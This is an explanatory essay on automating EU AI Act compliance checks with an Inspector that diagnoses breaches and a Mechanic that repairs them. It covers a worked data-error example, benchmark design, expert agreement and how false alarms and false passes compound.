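Two companies can breach the same article for different reasons. One may never have measured the accuracy of its ranking software, while the other measured it before release but not since. The first needs a test and the second needs monitoring, but both would receive the same verdict of "non-compliant". Marino and Lane therefore want the diagnosis to name at least the faulty component and the legal provision. If the diagnosis identifies a deliberately corrupted dataset but not the corrupted records, the Mechanic will need its own tool to find them.

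The closest existing match to this pair is software from the travel technology company Amadeus, described in *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and sorts the shortcomings into 20 types, such as "accuracy measured but no pass mark set". It then ranks possible repairs from a catalogue, but does not carry them out.

They tested it on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had found 37 shortcomings. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

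| | Shortcomings given the right type | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the list of types and a few examples | 24 of 37 | 29 |
| The Amadeus software | 32 of 37 | 8 |

Both methods correctly identified the general area of every shortcoming, such as logging or human oversight, which was easy because each questionnaire covered a specified area. They differed in how well they identified the exact type of shortcoming, and this affected the repairs. Of the five repairs that the Amadeus software ranked highest for each shortcoming, 87% were relevant on average, compared with 38% when GPT-4o proposed repairs directly. GPT-4o is an old model and the sample is tiny, so a current model might do much better. Driouich and colleagues also did not formally measure how often their two experts agreed.

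A detailed diagnosis does not always lead to a better repair. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) had two small models, Ornith and Gemma, write programs for 72 tasks. When automatic checks rejected a program, the model either started again or tried to repair the program using a description of the fault. Ornith solved 43 tasks by starting again and 38 by repairing, while Gemma solved 45 by starting again and 46 by repairing. Neither difference was statistically significant. A Mechanic may therefore need the option of discarding a faulty component and rebuilding it.

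### One faulty dataset in the loop

Suppose the applicant-ranking software learned from 200,000 past applications. In 6,000 of them, all from one employer, an export program swapped the start and end dates of the applicant's last job. Article 10(3) requires data to be as free of errors as possible, which the company interprets as allowing errors in at most 0.5% of records.

**First inspection.** The Inspector finds that 3% of the records have an end date before the start date. Its diagnosis might look like this:

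```
provision:   Article 10(3), errors in training data
component:   past applications, hash 41ab...
fault:       job ends before it starts
records:     6,000 of 200,000 (list attached)
limit:       0.5%
```

**First repair.** Suppose 4,000 of the 6,000 faulty records belong to applicants over 50, who number only 12,000 in the whole dataset. Deleting the faulty records would reduce this group's share from 6% to 4.1% and could make the data less representative, which Article 10 also covers. The Mechanic therefore swaps the dates back wherever the result fits the rest of the CV, which corrects 5,600 records and leaves errors in 0.2% of the dataset. It then retrains the ranking model on the corrected data.

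At the second inspection, the Inspector checks the whole system again, not just the dates. The data and the new model pass, but the technical documentation still describes the old dataset, which breaches Article 11.

**Second repair and final inspection.** The Mechanic updates the documentation, and the system passes.

An Inspector that had rechecked only the original fault would have missed the outdated file. Even the full inspection cannot find dates that are plausible but wrong, because it searches for impossible ones.

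### Splitting the roles between a developer and an auditor

Marino and Lane suggest that the developer could own the Mechanic while an auditing company or regulator owned the Inspector. This would provide an outside check without giving outsiders access to everything. But an auditor that could not see individual applications might only be able to report that more than 0.5% contained errors. The developer's Mechanic would then have to find the 6,000 records itself, which is easy for swapped dates but much harder for records that an attacker has altered to look normal.

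A very detailed diagnosis creates the opposite problem, because an auditor that tells a company exactly what to change and then judges the result is partly assessing its own advice. The AI Act already forbids notified bodies from providing consultancy that might compromise their independence. A company could avoid both problems by getting detailed diagnoses from its own Inspector and having the auditor run only the hidden test described earlier.

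It is also unclear who would run the outside Inspector. Most providers of Annex III systems can assess themselves, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no notified bodies had been formally designated under the Act by early 2026. The first experiments may therefore depend on private auditors and companies that volunteer.

### A benchmark made of whole systems

To measure progress, Marino and Lane propose a benchmark of AI system "snapshots". Each would contain everything that made up a system at one moment, including its training and test data, model parameters, code, documentation and logs. Some snapshots would comply with the law, and others would breach it in various ways. Human experts would write the correct diagnosis for each breach. The benchmark would also supply an Inspector and a Mechanic known to be reliable, so that researchers could test one part at a time.

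| What researchers would test | How they would test it | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| An Inspector's judgement | Compare its diagnoses with the experts' | Accuracy, precision, recall and time |
| The usefulness of its diagnoses | Give them to the reliable Mechanic, then inspect the results with the reliable Inspector | Share of systems successfully repaired |
| A Mechanic | Give it the experts' diagnoses, then inspect its repairs with the reliable Inspector | Success for each type of breach, number of inspections, time and side effects |
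| Readiness for release | Set limits on model size or storage | Whether the repaired system stays within them |
| The whole loop | Run a new Inspector and Mechanic together, then have the reliable Inspector or human experts judge the result | Success, time and share of endless loops |

Existing benchmarks test much less. AIReg-Bench, by Marino and colleagues, uses generated excerpts of documentation, and the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* uses short generated scenarios. Neither contains a dataset to correct or a model to retrain.

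A single snapshot is frozen, so it cannot show whether an Inspector notices a change in time. A series of snapshots of the same product, taken before and after each update, would test monitoring better.

### Finding real systems to test

Companies rarely publish the systems that the benchmark needs. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for systems in areas that the Act covers. They collected 128 public projects, of which ten met their criteria. They chose three of the ten, then dropped one because journalists, not its provider, had written the documentation. That left a tool for ranking CVs and one for marking structures in medical scans.

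The TERE4AI software searched each project's documentation for 44 facts that could determine its risk level. It could not find 38 of them for the CV tool and 39 for the medical tool. Some of the facts concern banned practices that a project might have no reason to mention, and the software did not read the code. Even so, two of the best public candidates had only three and two documentation files.

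A company has even less reason to publish a system that breaks the law, since the snapshot would be evidence against the company. Training data may also contain personal details that the company cannot lawfully share. Researchers could instead run their Inspectors on the company's computers, or on secure hardware, and receive only the scores. Authorities might encourage participation by promising not to use the snapshots for enforcement, but that promise would be hard to defend if researchers found a system harming people.

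### What counts as the right diagnosis?

The experts must also agree on the answers. All five experts in the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues considered the CV tool high-risk. For the medical tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three classes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69. They agreed most about documentation duties and least about requirements concerning AI-specific risks.

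Diagnosing a whole system is harder than either of these tasks. Two experts may notice the same fault, but one may call it unrepresentative data under Article 10 and the other poor accuracy under Article 15. A benchmark that accepted only one answer would penalise a good Inspector. The benchmark should accept every diagnosis that the experts consider defensible, and keep each expert's judgement so that researchers can separate clear cases from disputed ones.

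### A benchmark that needs what it is meant to find

The proposal is also circular. Researchers need the benchmark to learn which Inspectors are reliable, but the benchmark needs a reliable Inspector to judge repairs. Marino and Lane warn that an immature Inspector might approve inadequate repairs. The experts' diagnoses solve part of the problem, because researchers can compare a new Inspector's diagnoses with them directly. But a repaired system is a new system that no expert has examined, so the existing diagnoses do not help researchers check the Inspector's judgment of it.

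One solution is to plant the faults. Researchers could take a compliant snapshot, swap the dates in 6,000 records and retrain the model. They would then know exactly what was wrong, and could compare the repaired records with the originals. Human experts could examine a sample of the repaired systems for new faults. This method would cover only the kinds of fault researchers had thought of, so the benchmark would still need some real breaches.

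A reliable judge is hard to build even for software, where the answers are much clearer than in law. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite for AI agents that reconstruct old programs. The researchers found 28 defects in their own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the AI model. They also solved each test by the prescribed method and found four pass marks that the method could not reach. The builders of a compliance benchmark could similarly have engineers repair some snapshots by hand to confirm that a compliant result is possible.

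### How errors add up

Small error rates become large when a system must pass many checks. Suppose an Inspector checks the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and correctly clears a compliant system on each one 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it clears the system on all seven is:

0.95⁷ = 0.70

Three in ten fully compliant systems would therefore get at least one false alarm. To clear 95% of compliant systems, the Inspector would have to be about 99.3% accurate on each requirement.

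Frequent checks have the same effect. If an Inspector has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ = 0.97

To reduce that chance to 5%, the Inspector could raise a false alarm on only about one day in 7,100.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The Inspector could clear anywhere from 65% of compliant systems, if errors on the seven requirements never coincide, to 95%, if one misunderstanding causes them all. If it always gives the same answer about an unchanged system, it might raise a false alarm every day of the year or never.

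*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checks written by language models, suggests that false alarms cluster. Checks that rejected every answer to a task, right or wrong, produced 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. Engineers can therefore remove many false alarms by finding and replacing a few broken checks. Before anyone uses a new check, it should have to accept at least one example known to be compliant.

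### Why more judges may not help

False passes cluster too, which makes it harder to catch them with a second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

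effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel beat its best single member on only one dataset, by a negligible 0.2 percentage points.

These judges were older models and the task was not legal, so the exact figures may not apply to compliance. But the result is a reason to combine different kinds of evidence instead of asking several models to read the same file.

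### A false pass ends the loop

A Mechanic can repair only faults the Inspector reports. In the programming experiment, Ornith's first attempts failed 35 of the 72 tasks, but the automatic checks passed 17 of those 35 attempts. Even a perfect Mechanic could therefore have raised Ornith's success rate only from 51% to 76%. Of the programs that passed the checks across all attempts, 25 of Ornith's 69 and 11 of Gemma's 62 were wrong.

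Repeating the loop does not solve this problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that when a program tries again until an imperfect check accepts the result, the check's false passes limit how often the final result is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for that limit. In terms of repairs, it is:

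share of passes that are genuine = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance that an attempted repair works, t is the chance that the Inspector passes a good repair, and f is the chance that it passes a bad one. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that these chances stay the same. If t is 95%, the results are:

| Chance that a repair works | Chance that a bad repair passes | Share of passes that are genuine |
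|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |

With enough attempts, every system in the table would pass, but almost half of those in the middle row would still break the law. A pass from the same Inspector is less reliable when the fault is hard to repair, because the Mechanic gives it more bad repairs to judge. Benchmarks should therefore report results for hard and easy faults separately.

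### Can anyone measure compliance?

Marino and Lane acknowledge doubts that their project is feasible. Besides the unsolved technical problems mentioned earlier, critics point out that researchers have no agreed benchmarks for bias or interpretability. Some doubt that anyone can show that a large language model meets a given legal specification. Marino and Lane ask how an Inspector and Mechanic could succeed where no other method has.

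Marino and Lane also doubt whether compliance can be benchmarked, because it may be too subjective to have the objectively correct answers a benchmark needs. Some scholars consider compliance hard to measure and "not binary". Marino and Lane assume the opposite for their proposal, but recommend that researchers watch closely for grey areas.

These doubts apply more to some requirements than to others. In the Amadeus test, the software correctly identified every case in which a company kept its logs for less than the required six months (an F1 score of 1.00), but it scored only 0.68 on whether the people overseeing a system had enough information about it. A single score for the whole Act would hide this difference, so researchers should report accuracy for each requirement.

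### The order of the work

Marino and Lane list several research priorities but do not rank them. The following order reflects which results depend on others.

**Agreed measures** come first, because a test case has no correct answer until people agree what counts as a pass. In their July 2026 report for the Computing Research Association, Chaudhri and colleagues call for standard evaluation methods that cover several areas of regulation. They also want shared repositories of executable rules, so that institutions do not each have to translate the same requirement. Their proposals concern regulation in general. Public agencies could start by publishing structured versions of their most important rules.

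The programme would next have to deliver **real test cases**. Chaudhri and colleagues call for benchmark datasets and collections of text labelled by experts. Tao and colleagues want researchers to study compliance tools themselves, partly because no common standard governs them. A useful early project would be to build a few complete snapshots for one use, such as recruitment, instead of thousands of short scenarios covering every use in Annex III.

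Researchers can develop **attestation** alongside the test cases, but they need the agreed measures to know which facts to prove. Chaudhri and colleagues recommend building zero-knowledge proofs into compliance systems from the start, but consider them less suitable for rules that require discretion.

**Checkers that combine documents with tests** need both trustworthy evidence and realistic cases. Marino and Lane point out that existing tools examine either text or the models and datasets. A combined checker could find contradictions between the documents and the system itself. For example, the ranking company's file might report 97% accuracy when a test of the current model finds 91%, and neither source alone would reveal the discrepancy.

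**Repair tools** depend on these checkers, because only a reliable inspection can show whether a repair worked. Marino and Lane want researchers to list every tool a Mechanic would need, which would also show which breaches no existing method can repair. Researchers can work on individual repairs in the meantime, but it would be unwise to let a Mechanic change a live system until an Inspector had a low and well-measured rate of false passes.

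### Who would pay for it?

Companies already have a reason to buy tools that make compliance cheaper, but they have less reason to pay for public test cases that would also help their competitors. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several ways for governments and other funders to speed up the work:

- build curated datasets for developing compliance tools
- subsidise computing for developers of these tools
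- build prototypes for laws that already exist
- promise in advance to buy, or otherwise pay for, tools that meet a set standard
- give developers of compliance tools early access to AI models that are not yet public

The datasets should have priority. An advance promise to buy a tool works only if the buyer can test whether the tool meets the standard. Without a good benchmark, a government might pay for the tool that passed the most systems, even if many of those passes were false. A prototype would carry less risk and could show early which parts of a law are too vague to automate.

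### Trials against human assessors

The last step is to find out whether the system does better than people. Marino and Lane want the benchmark to record time and cost partly to allow this comparison. Chaudhri and colleagues would judge such systems by whether they reduce costs and delays while staying faithful to the law and procedurally fair.

A trial could compare human assessors without software, software alone, and assessors using the software. Each group would examine both compliant systems and systems with known faults. Researchers would count false passes, false alarms and hours of work, including time spent setting up the software and correcting its mistakes. They would also need to follow some repaired systems for months to see whether the repairs lasted.

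Such a trial would need far more material than researchers have now. Suppose human assessors wrongly pass 20% of non-compliant systems and the software halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 200 non-compliant systems for each group, or 600 for all three. Giving every group the same systems would reduce the total, as long as no assessor examined the same system twice.
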